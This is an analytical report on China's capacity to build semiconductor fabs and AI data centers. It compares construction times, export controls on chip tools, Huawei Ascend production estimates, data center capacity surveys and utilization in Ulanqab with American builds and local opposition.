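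In a talk reported by the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, Herbert Blaschitz of the fab builder Exyte said a large modern fab costs more than $20 billion, of which the building is only $4–6 billion. Most of the rest goes to about 2,000 tools, which have an average of 50 connections each, or 100,000 in total. *Closing The Loop* (Wachsnicht, 2022) describes planning the whole project backwards from tool installation.

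Engineers also have to test the building's systems under load, as Exyte's *How a semiconductor fab becomes real* explains. During qualification, the next stage, they run test wafers through each tool and the whole process, and customers try out samples.

The last stage is raising the *yield*, the share of chips that work. New memory lines typically need nine to twelve months to reach meaningful yields, according to CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working*. Large chips are the hardest, because a single defect can ruin one. If defects fall randomly across the wafer:

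yield = e^(−defects per mm² × chip area in mm²)

The research group Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a 70 percent yield. On the same production line, an 800 mm² AI chip would have a yield of only 12 percent.

Fabs need little electricity relative to their cost. An advanced fab can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes, which is roughly 60 megawatts at American rates of use. The huge amount of power capacity China is adding therefore matters far more for data centers than for fabs. But fabs need very reliable power. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, Samsung's fab there shut down for weeks, costing the company over $270 million.

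### Construction times for 635 fabs

The best long-run data come from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 new fabs built between 1990 and 2020.

| | Average days, 1990–2020 | Average days, 2010s | New fabs, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
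| Japan | 584 | | |
| South Korea | 620 | | |
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 | 27 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 | | |
| China | 701 | 675 | 95 |
| Americas | 736 | 918 (United States) | 22 (United States) |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | | |

In the 2010s, China built fabs eight months faster than the United States and only a month slower than Taiwan. Most of the gap with the United States opened because American construction slowed down. American fabs took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s, slightly less than Chinese fabs took in the 2010s.

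Most American permits are obtained before construction starts, so getting them would add to the 918 days rather than explain them, though VerWey partly blames permits for the slow pace. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a 2017 finding that permitting takes 12 to 18 months for larger American fabs. In 2024 Congress exempted many subsidized fabs from federal environmental review, which should shorten permitting. Chinese fabs need only a filing and the usual consents.

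The sample also leaves out expansions of existing fabs, which leading companies such as TSMC and Samsung often prefer to building on a new site. And it is weak evidence of how good Chinese chipmakers are. China built 32 fabs that could start at least 100,000 wafers a month, in an average of 655 days, while the rest of the world built 24. But foreign companies, including Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, owned most of the advanced ones in China, so the construction speed is better evidence about Chinese builders and local governments.

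### Newer fabs

Four fabs built since 2016 show how much the company and the country each matter:

| Fab | Construction began | Volume production | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Nanjing, China | July 2016 | May 2018 | 22 |
| YMTC, Wuhan, China | December 2016 | September 2019 | 33 |
| TSMC and partners, Kumamoto, Japan | April 2022 | December 2024 | 32 |
| TSMC, Arizona | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 43 |

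TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, took about twice as long to complete its factory in Arizona as its factory in Nanjing. In 2023 it blamed the Arizona delay on a shortage of workers who could install equipment, a step that comes after the building is up. YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, started building a factory in China within six months of TSMC's start in Nanjing but took 11 months longer to complete it. TSMC brought to Nanjing a manufacturing process it already used in Taiwan, while YMTC was still developing its own.

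In Kumamoto, crews working around the clock finished the building in about 20 months. The fab then needed another year to reach volume production.

Blaschitz's figures support this. He said that fabs take 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, from permitting and design to the start of production, and cost twice as much to build there as in Taiwan. His figure for Taiwan is about 20 months, but it comes from a single fab and may not include permitting and design. He attributes the difference to experience, saying that Taiwanese drawings have half the detail of Western ones because the crews already know what to do.

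The shortest construction time claimed recently is for CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. TweakTown reports an estimate by Citrini Research, an investment-research firm, that CXMT builds cleanrooms in about 12 months, compared with 21 to 24 months for other DRAM makers.

### How the state pays

In 2014 the central government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, with 138.7 billion yuan. It added a second fund of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. The finance ministry, state banks and other state-owned companies supply most of the money, and the funds buy shares in chip companies and in individual fabs. The three funds total about $100 billion, enough for perhaps five fabs of the size Blaschitz describes. That leaves a lot for banks and cities to pay. In 2022 anti-corruption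 investigators detained several of the Big Fund's managers, including its chief.

Cities often invest earlier and take more of the risk. According to Sinolytics' *Chinese memory chips*, Hefei's government supplied 80 percent of the first 18 billion yuan for CXMT and kept supporting it through years of losses. Some cities have even owned whole fabs. In the 2000s Chengdu and Wuhan paid for fabs and hired SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to run them. The Wuhan fab became XMC, which is now part of YMTC.

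Hefei's investment in CXMT has paid off on paper. CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai in July 2026, and by the end of the first week investors valued it at 3.54 trillion yuan ($523 billion), according to Fortune's *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (2026). The listing raised $8.6 billion. Even so, Shanghai and Beijing have both offered CXMT money and other support to build there, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*.

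### The fab in Wuhan that never made a chip

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) started in 2017 with a plan to spend 128 billion yuan and make some of the most advanced chips in China. Its founders had no experience in the industry. A district government in Wuhan paid 200 million yuan for a 10 percent stake, while the private company that was supposed to hold the other 90 percent paid nothing.

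The project looked convincing for a while. HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief at TSMC, to run it. In December 2019 it held a ceremony for the arrival of a chip-printing machine from the Dutch company ASML. Within weeks it pledged the unused machine to a bank as collateral for a 580 million yuan loan. HSMC was also failing to pay contractors, and in July 2020 the district government admitted that the project might run out of money. The district government took over HSMC that November and dismissed the staff in early 2021.

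HSMC had land, a half-finished building, political support and a famous manager, but it never had a working manufacturing process. Nobody with authority over the project seems to have checked whether it could get one.

In October 2020 the NDRC criticized companies entering the chip industry with no experience, no technology and no talent. It said that whoever backs a chip project is responsible for it, and promised more "window guidance", meaning informal instructions to officials and companies before they commit. A fab still formally requires only filing, not approval, but a city that wants to back an unknown company with billions of yuan now has good reason to ask Beijing first. Established companies such as SMIC and CXMT, which are the ones that would matter in a takeoff, have less to fear from this.

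### Export controls on tools

Chipmakers print patterns on wafers with lithography machines, or scanners. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never allowed one to go to China. SMIC relies on the previous generation, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners. To print features too fine for a single DUV pass, SMIC has to print the same layer in several passes, which takes longer and adds chances for error.

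The United States widened the restrictions in October 2022. Its rules cover tools for making processors at roughly 14 nanometers or below, DRAM at 18 nanometers or below, and flash memory with 128 or more layers. (The nanometer figures are mostly names for generations, and smaller numbers are more advanced.) The rules also bar suppliers from maintaining tools used for DRAM in that range, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025*. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023.

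These controls can stop even a finished fab. The DRAM maker JHICC was about to start production in Jinjiang, Fujian province, when the United States blacklisted it in October 2018. American suppliers pulled out their engineers, and JHICC stopped work within months. SMIC had a milder setback in 2022, when it said that late delivery of key equipment would delay a new Beijing fab by one or two quarters.

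The controls have not stopped the industry, however. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that CXMT announced mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM in September 2026. Chinese companies bought many tools before the rules tightened, and they can still buy older types.

Congress may close some of those gaps. The MATCH Act would give the American government 150 days to assess whether allies had matched its controls on chip tools and servicing, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). If they hadn't, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies' equipment. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that lawmakers are trying to attach the bill to the annual defense act and pass it before the holiday recess. China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, and the Dutch government is fighting the bill with support from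 Germany, France and other EU countries.

China is trying to make its own scanners. Citrini Research expects the Chinese company SMEE to begin volume production of immersion scanners around the end of 2026, and SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to the electronics company Huawei, to follow in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* says that neither has yet delivered a commercial immersion scanner, and that Chinese scanners are unlikely to produce much DRAM before the early 2030s. The sceptical view seems more likely, because once SMEE can build the machines, fabs will still have to learn to use them at good yields. Chinese EUV scanners are further away, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at roughly the 5-nanometer level until at least the end of the decade.

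### Chinese fabs in late 2026

| Company | Makes | Capacity in 2026 (wafers a month) | Planned or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, advanced lines only | Processors | 60,000 | 80,000 in 2027 |
| CXMT | DRAM | 350,000 by year's end | 950,000 in 2030 |
| YMTC | Flash memory, some DRAM | 50,000 for DRAM | Two more fabs, up to 100,000 each |
| Swaysure | DRAM | None | 140,000 in 2030 |
| JHICC | DRAM | None | 60,000 in its first phase |

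The SMIC figures are forecasts from SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), and the DRAM figures are Citrini's. The information on YMTC's new fabs comes from Jiemian News' *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens*.

Swaysure, a company linked to Huawei, has finished a huge fab in Shenzhen, but Citrini doesn't count any output from it in 2026. JHICC, which was blacklisted eight years ago, expects equipment for its first phase by the end of the year. Together, the two companies have room for 260,000 wafers a month. China would therefore start a takeoff with large fab buildings that still lack equipment.

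SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). This is weak evidence about AI processors, because the "AI-related" products that SMIC credited for beating its forecast were mainly power-management, memory and controller chips.

CXMT has grown from 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 to close to the 375,000 of Micron, the American company that ranks third in DRAM. Micron gets more memory from each wafer, so CXMT is further behind in memory output than in wafers. CXMT is building near Shanghai and Hefei and considering a sixth fab in Beijing. The Chinese government is also pushing it to share its technology with JHICC, Swaysure and XMC, which could fill the empty buildings faster but would spread experienced engineers over more sites.

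Huawei's own processor fabs are the hardest to assess. In 2025 SemiAnalysis thought they could rival or surpass SMIC's capacity by 2026, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. There is little public sign of that yet. In August 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7-nanometer foundry. But a foundry makes chips for other companies, so a plant that supplied only Huawei might not count as one.

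### How many AI chips China can make

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips and sells them under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. These chips need fast memory, preferably high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM chips stacked on top of one another. Epoch AI built up its estimate from the memory available to Huawei:

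| Memory | Ascend chips | Computing power (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | About 120,000 |
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | About 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 | About 380,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. The split in the last column is calculated from the speed of each type of Ascend.

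Other Chinese companies add to Huawei's output. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei supplies about 80 percent of Chinese AI computing power, which would make the national total about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A reasonable range for Chinese production in 2026 is therefore one to two million chips. By comparison, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million much faster chips, with the computing power of 23 million H100s.

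Published estimates vary far more than that. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis projected 805,000. Much of the difference probably comes from foreign parts. Huawei had stockpiled over 2.9 million *dies*, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC despite export controls. Some reports also count dies instead of chips. Huawei's plan for 2026 included up to 1.6 million dies, according to a Bloomberg report in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per chip, that is enough for up to 800,000 chips.

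Analysts also disagree about what holds production back. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) emphasizes the competition for SMIC's wafers, while SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI think memory is the tighter limit.

A rough calculation supports the second view. The newest Ascend, the 950, uses two dies of about 400 mm². A wafer holds around 143 of them. With as many defects as in Epoch AI's phone example, 35 percent would work, giving 50 good dies, or 25 chips. To make 1.5 million chips a year, SMIC would need:

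1,500,000 ÷ 25 ÷ 12 = 5,000 wafers a month

That is about 8 percent of SMIC's forecast advanced capacity. Even if yields were half as good and a fifth of the chips failed during packaging, Huawei would need 12,500 wafers a month, or 21 percent of that capacity. Phone processors and other AI companies need wafers too, and SMIC's real capacity could be well below the forecast. But SMIC would have to do much worse than this for logic wafers to be the main limit on Ascend production.

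Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks high for 2026, unless CXMT has been supplying Huawei with an older or custom type. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that CXMT's yield for HBM3E, the type in many current AI chips, is only 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at the market leader, SK Hynix. At the end of October, CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume.

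Small improvements in the success rate of each layer in an HBM stack could greatly increase output. Suppose a stack has eight layers and one bad layer ruins it. A 25 percent stack yield then means each layer succeeds 84 percent of the time. Raising each layer's success rate to 92 percent would bring the stack yield to 51 percent and double CXMT's output without any new construction.

The stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic case, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. Huawei could do better by using more of the slower memory, as it did in 2026, but chips with that memory suit fewer kinds of work.

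### What faster construction saves

We can roughly estimate the schedule for a new memory fab from Citrini's cleanroom times, the usual time to raise yields, and an assumed nine months to install and qualify tools.

| Stage | CXMT (months) | Other DRAM makers (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Building and cleanroom | 12 | 21–24 |
| Tool installation and qualification | 9 | 9 |
| Climb to good yields | 9–12 | 9–12 |
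| Total | 30–33 | 39–45 |

Fast construction saves CXMT 9 to 12 months, about a quarter of the total time. This is an advantage in an industry where demand can change within a year, but only if the tools are ready when the cleanroom is.

The later stages may also be slower in China. JPMorgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from wafer start to finished package at SMIC, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. This delays deliveries and slows learning, because engineers may have to wait months to find out whether a process change worked.

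A fab begun on the first day of a takeoff would therefore add little chip production for two and a half years, even at CXMT's pace. Until then, China's chip output would depend on the tools it already had. Many of the most important are foreign scanners that need spare parts and maintenance, so a ban on servicing could reduce production at existing fabs.

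## Data center surveys and reports from building sites

A data center needs none of the delicate manufacturing tools of a chip factory, so builders can finish one much sooner. SemiAnalysis divides a data center into the site, the shell (the building) and the systems that keep servers running. Crews level the land and put up the shell, then install the systems. These include a substation that lowers the voltage of grid power, batteries and generators for power cuts, cooling equipment, and fiber-optic links to customers. The servers go in last, and in an AI data center their chips usually cost more than everything else combined.

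Companies normally describe a data center's size by its IT capacity, the most power its servers can draw. Cooling and other equipment use extra electricity, which engineers express as power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total electricity used ÷ electricity used by the servers

A full 100-megawatt (MW) site with a PUE of 1.2 draws 120 MW from the grid.

### Eastern Data, Western Compute

*“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, by Irene and Nick, reports that in 2022 about 80 percent of China's computing was in the east and 70 percent of its renewable energy was in the west. The government launched the Eastern Data, Western Compute program that year to move computing closer to the energy. Planners wanted inland sites to do work that can tolerate a delay, such as training AI models, and sites near the big cities to handle users' requests.

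The NDRC named eight national hubs for data centers. Four surround big cities: Beijing and Tianjin, Shanghai and its neighbors, the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macau area, and Chengdu and Chongqing. The others are Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia.

Irene and Nick, who write for the newsletter ChinaTalk, argue that most new capacity has gone to cheap land just outside rich eastern cities. They cite a government institute's 2025 list of the leading provinces, which begins with Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Damien Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, finds the largest clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. Both can be right, because a province with many scattered sites can have more capacity than one with a single large cluster.

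Officials justified the policy partly by saying that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. But Irene and Nick cite an estimate that electricity is only about 5 percent of the total three-year cost of a 400 MW site, including construction and chips. Halving the price of power would save 2.5 percent of that total, about what a company would lose if its building and chips sat idle for one month out of 36. The better reason to build inland is that a company can get a lot of power there soon.

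Ma points out that in the energy plan for 2026 to 2030, officials treat computing as electricity demand that can absorb surplus wind and solar power. They also endorse "green direct connection", in which a wind or solar farm supplies a data center over a dedicated line.

### Rules for data centers

A developer has to file a data center project but doesn't need approval for the investment. Other rules limit where it can build and what it can install:

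| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Energy-conservation review | Needed for projects that use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year |
| Efficiency | PUE of at most 1.25 for new large sites, or 1.2 in the national hubs |
| Green power | 80 percent of electricity for new sites in the national hubs |
| Utilization | At least 60 percent overall, and no new large sites in cities where existing ones are below 50 percent |
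| Foreign AI chips | None in new state-funded sites |

The energy review applies to almost every AI data center, because a steady load of only 0.6 MW reaches the threshold. The efficiency limits, which the NDRC and other ministries set in 2024, are easiest to meet in cold places, where outside air does much of the cooling. Companies can meet the green-power quota by buying certificates, so a site that complies may still run on coal power at night.

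The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, from an Australian policy institute, describes the utilization rules. Enforcement is probably uneven, because building continues in places with many empty data halls.

Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data center projects less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign AI chips or cancel orders for them. The Strategist reported that China also began subsidizing up to half the electricity costs of data centers that use Chinese chips, which need more power than foreign ones for the same work. These measures give Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers but leave state-funded sites competing for a small domestic supply. Beijing could quickly drop the ban on foreign chips in a takeoff, although American export controls would still apply.

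### The SemiAnalysis survey

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, September 2026) is SemiAnalysis's first survey of China. It tracks more than 1,000 data centers run by over 60 operators.

| Region | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|
| United States, end of 2026 | 56 |
| China | More than 24 |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | About 15 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | About 14 |
| Latin America | About 2 |

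China has about 20 GW more in projects with completion dates, and about 30 GW that companies have only announced. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, occupies roughly a fifth of the existing capacity and rents nearly all of that share. State-owned telephone carriers own a third of the existing capacity.

Everlyn and colleagues write that China "routinely" delivers 100 MW data centers in under 12 months, which they attribute to plentiful power and labor and a lack of public protest. But *China Mobile AI Cards* (Sean, 2026) reports that industry sources told Shanghai Securities News there is a serious wait for power. The sources said a data hall takes four to five months to build, while approval for its substation takes about 18 months.

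Both accounts can be true if developers secure power long before construction or choose industrial parks that already have it. A developer that waited for substation approval before starting the hall would need almost two years, so the 12-month figure seems to cover only construction. In a takeoff, a site with a finished substation would be much more valuable than one with a cheap lease but no finished substation.

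SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data, so outsiders can't check most of the survey. The company builds its global database from property records, power use, public-records requests and satellite images, according to its *Datacenter Industry Model*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* contrasts SemiAnalysis with Epoch AI, which publishes its method but mainly covers the United States. Epoch AI dates land clearing and finished roofs from satellite images and estimates capacity from the cooling equipment, according to its *Methodology*.

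Electricity use provides a rough check on how full the data centers are. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, reports that Chinese computing centers used about 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of 19 GW. With a PUE of 1.4, the servers alone would have drawn 14 GW, or 58 percent of the capacity SemiAnalysis counted in late 2026, some of which didn't exist in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with many half-empty halls. But the official total probably includes thousands of small server rooms that SemiAnalysis doesn't track and that AI companies couldn't use anyway.

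### Why estimates differ fifteenfold

Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Part of the reason is that many operators are private and most records are in Chinese. But analysts can also get very different answers by counting different things, as figures for the single city of Ulanqab demonstrate:

| What is counted | Reported figure | In gigawatts |
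|---|---|---|
| Racks in signed projects | More than 7 million | 17.5 |
| Operating and planned capacity, June 2026 | 12.5 GW | 12.5 |
| Racks built | 720,000 | 1.8 |
| Racks in operation | 460,000 | 1.2 |
| Electricity expected in 2026 | 9 billion kilowatt-hours | 1.0 on average |
| Electricity used in 2025 | 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours | 0.5 on average |

A rack is a cabinet that holds servers, and the table converts racks to power at China's official standard of 2.5 kilowatts each. The highest figure is 35 times the lowest. The number of signed racks comes from *Grassland city in N China's Inner Mongolia transforms into an AI computing hub* (People's Daily Online, 2026), the numbers of built and operating racks from *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging as a computing hub* (Zhang, 2026), and the electricity figures from *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub*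 (Xinhua, 2026). All three are state media reports that mostly relay what local officials said. The 12.5 GW figure comes from *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a Chinese commentary.

Estimates of AI chips have a similar problem. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from the use of Chinese AI models that they need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumes that only 20 percent of the country's chips are in use at any time, which raises its total to 2.8 million. At 40 percent, the total would be 1.4 million.

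### Ulanqab

Ulanqab began trying to attract data centers in 2013, when Huawei visited its high-tech zone. In 2018, Apple agreed to build one there. Officials now count 109 signed projects worth more than 700 billion yuan. In the high-tech zone alone, nearly 30,000 workers were building 22 data centers in October 2026.

The signed projects cover about ten times as many racks as companies have built, so they are mostly ambitions. For example, Bloomberg reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was considering a 1 GW site in Ulanqab, but sources told China Daily that neither the company nor the city had made a commitment (*Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers*, 2026). DeepSeek was renting a limited amount of equipment there instead.

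About 36 percent of the finished racks were not in operation, but fast growth could explain much of that. If a city doubles its racks in a year and each new hall takes 12 months to fill, about a quarter of all racks will be empty at the end of the year. Halls at GDS, a large Chinese operator, take 12 months to fill, according to *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean 2026).

Official figures for the first half of 2026 also suggest that the data halls are filling with working servers. Xinhua reports that investment in Ulanqab's computing industry grew 39 percent from a year earlier and the industry's electricity use grew 90 percent, while its revenue grew only 12 percent. Operators apparently earned much less per unit of electricity, which fits accounts of a price war among data center owners.

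VNET's project is one of the few with known dates for both the search for land and the start of operation. The company's manager scouted the area in 2022, and the first phase opened in October 2024, about two to three years later. That is much longer than the 12 months that builders quote for construction.

### The Galaxy campus

*We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) describes a September 2026 tour of Galaxy, a data center campus in Ulanqab that the wind-turbine maker Envision is building for two internet companies. It will have up to 800 MW of IT capacity. Envision delivered the first 120 MW within a year, for about a fifth of what it would cost in the United States. The whole campus should be finished at the end of 2027.

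Envision makes much bigger claims. *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (Global Times, August 2026) reported that the park was complete and running, with a planned capacity of 2 GW and room for a million AI chips. A month later, Tan and colleagues found most of the campus still under construction. A Huawei system of 384 Ascend chips draws about 560 kilowatts, so 120 MW is enough for roughly 82,000 chips. A million chips would need about 1.5 GW, so that figure can only describe Envision's long-term plan.

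Envision builds its own wind farms and a dedicated power line for the campus, and makes the batteries that smooth the supply. Its turbine-blade factory is across the road. Liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop, without the central chillers that most American sites have. Tan and colleagues say returns on such projects are low, but Envision also gains a customer for its power and equipment.

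The low cost depends partly on cheap labor. Everlyn and colleagues call factory-made modules the standard way to build in China, but the Galaxy article says that Chinese builders rarely go fully modular because they can hire so many workers. American companies with fewer electricians have more reason to assemble things in a factory.

### Power, water and residents in Ulanqab

A UCloud employee told Zhang that electricity in Ulanqab costs about 0.32 yuan (4.8 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. Another operator, Centrin Data, has 300 MW of its own wind and solar, connected by a 16-kilometer line. It expects to use 848 million kilowatt-hours a year from them, an average of 97 MW. Its battery can supply only 45 MW, so the site still relies on the public grid when the wind drops.

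A city official told Xinhua that the land around the new "zero-carbon" industrial park could hold 10 GW of wind and solar plants. They would generate more than 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 3.4 GW, which Xinhua calls enough for future growth. That would cover several times today's demand, but only about a fifth of the 17.5 GW in signed projects.

Regional rules forbid data centers from cooling with groundwater. VNET says it uses only reclaimed water and turns on its sprays only on the hottest days. These claims come from officials and a company. The region is also dry, so the reclaimed water could have had other uses.

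Residents' views are harder to find. State media mostly quote people who gain from the boom, such as a graduate who works at UCloud in her home town. Tan and colleagues say the region faces no backlash, but Lee reports concern about water and livelihoods.

### The fastest American builds

The best American builders are about as fast as those in Ulanqab:

| Site | First phase | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
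| Galaxy, Ulanqab | 120 MW | Within 12 months | Envision's own wind farms and a dedicated line |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | About 200 MW | About 12 months to the first servers | Grid connection, plus an on-site gas plant |
| Nebius, New Jersey | 50 MW | 10–11 months | Mostly on-site generation |
| xAI's Colossus, Memphis | 100,000 Nvidia chips | 122 days, according to xAI | Gas turbines and batteries, then 150 MW from the grid |

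xAI built Colossus so quickly because it put it in an empty appliance factory in 2024. The local utility couldn't initially supply enough electricity, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 of them in 2025, when xAI had no air-pollution permit for any. The county later permitted 15. For its next site, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI researchers quoted by TechSpot.

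At Abilene, the developer Crusoe broke ground in June 2024, and Oracle began installing servers for OpenAI a year later. The landowner, Lancium, had been preparing the site and its grid connection since about 2021. The short construction time therefore excludes several years of preparation, much as it would for a plot in a Chinese industrial park.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) found in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that an American data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. In several large cities, the wait for a grid connection alone is seven to ten years. Many companies now avoid that wait with their own gas turbines or fuel cells, but these can run into permit problems and equipment shortages. Some American developers quietly buy Chinese transformers to save time.

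### Opposition and cancellations in the United States

In 2026 the developer QTS canceled its part of Digital Gateway, a huge planned data center complex in Virginia. In *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, Hsiao (2026) takes the cancellation as evidence that land, power and local support may now matter as much as chips. By April, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed temporary bans on new data centers, and at least four Indiana counties had adopted their own. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban.

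Global Times cites research by Data Center Watch and Carbon Direct finding that local resistance blocked or delayed projects worth tens of billions of dollars in 2025 and more than $130 billion in part of 2026. Such totals include projects that developers later move or redesign, and some that were never likely to go ahead.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reject a popular claim that half of the American data center capacity due in 2026 was delayed or canceled. In the six months to June, they changed their year-end forecast by about 1 percent for data centers that big technology companies build themselves and by less than 5 percent for rented ones. Most canceled projects had no equipment on order. Maine had less than 5 MW of capacity planned.

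That is good evidence that opposition had little effect on data centers opening in 2026, but weaker evidence about later years. Those sites had secured land and permits long before. A project that loses a zoning vote now would have opened around 2028 or later, so the loss would reduce capacity then, unless its developer finds another site.

Well-funded projects can also be delayed. Oracle expected its Stargate site in New Mexico to open in the first half of 2027. The site's gas turbines couldn't get air permits in time, so in April 2026 the project switched to fuel cells. These also need gas, but in March the state had refused to let the new pipeline that would supply it cross state land. In May federal regulators ordered a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the site to get its first power in 2029.

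### Empty halls and a shortage of AI computing

赛格大道 reports that Alibaba's chief executive has said almost no AI chips in its cloud are idle. It also cites a government institute's figure that customers used only 36.8 percent of the AI computing time available in China in 2025, or 1.4 billion of 3.8 billion chip-hours.

The two statements probably describe different chips. If they ran all year, 434,000 chips would provide 3.8 billion chip-hours. Huawei alone made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, so the institute's total must leave out a large part of the national stock, quite possibly the private clusters of companies like Alibaba.

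"Utilization" also has several meanings. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (心智观察所, 2026) lists five, including the share of racks with equipment in them, the share of machines switched on and how heavily the chips are used. It criticizes a widely repeated claim that 80 percent of China's data centers are idle for mixing AI sites with ordinary ones. A similar claim appeared in 2025, when TechRadar relayed Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of new computing capacity was unused.

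Utilization can be even lower at a badly placed site. The state-run Science and Technology Daily described an AI center more than 20 kilometers outside a western city. Fewer than half of its racks had servers, and those servers were in use less than 30 percent of the time, so the center was using less than 15 percent of its potential.

Location is one cause of the mismatch. Companies that answer users' requests want computers near those users, and engineers are hard to find at remote sites. Ulanqab has done better than most inland cities partly because it is only about 240 kilometers from Beijing. Data takes 2.1 milliseconds to get there, and a train takes 100 minutes.

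Many halls also have the wrong design. Chinese operators originally built them for many small customers, at a few kilowatts per rack. A current Nvidia rack with 72 chips draws around 120 kilowatts, about the same as 48 standard Chinese racks. An old hall may have plenty of floor space but lack the wiring and liquid cooling to run such a rack.

Export controls limit the supply of chips for Chinese data centers. *The Mirror Scarcity 镜像稀缺* (2026) argues that a Chinese company could build a 100 MW campus in Ulanqab within a year but couldn't fill it with AI processors. ByteDance and others therefore also rent computing power abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese companies to lease almost 4 GW of data centers outside China by 2029.

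In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) blames software problems and poor scheduling for leaving older and weaker chips unused while advanced ones run short. Programs written for Nvidia chips often need expensive changes to run on Chinese ones. Many local governments planned for companies to train their own models, but most customers now only want to run existing ones. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) reports that an executive at a November industry meeting said surplus and shortage exist at the same time.

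### The arguments over building ahead of demand

One argument for building early is that an empty hall costs little compared with the chips that will fill it. Land, substations and power lines take the longest to arrange and stay useful for decades. The 260,000 idle racks in Ulanqab have a capacity of 650 MW, enough for about 450,000 Ascend chips if the owners could upgrade the halls. In a takeoff, a company with chips could start using that space within months.

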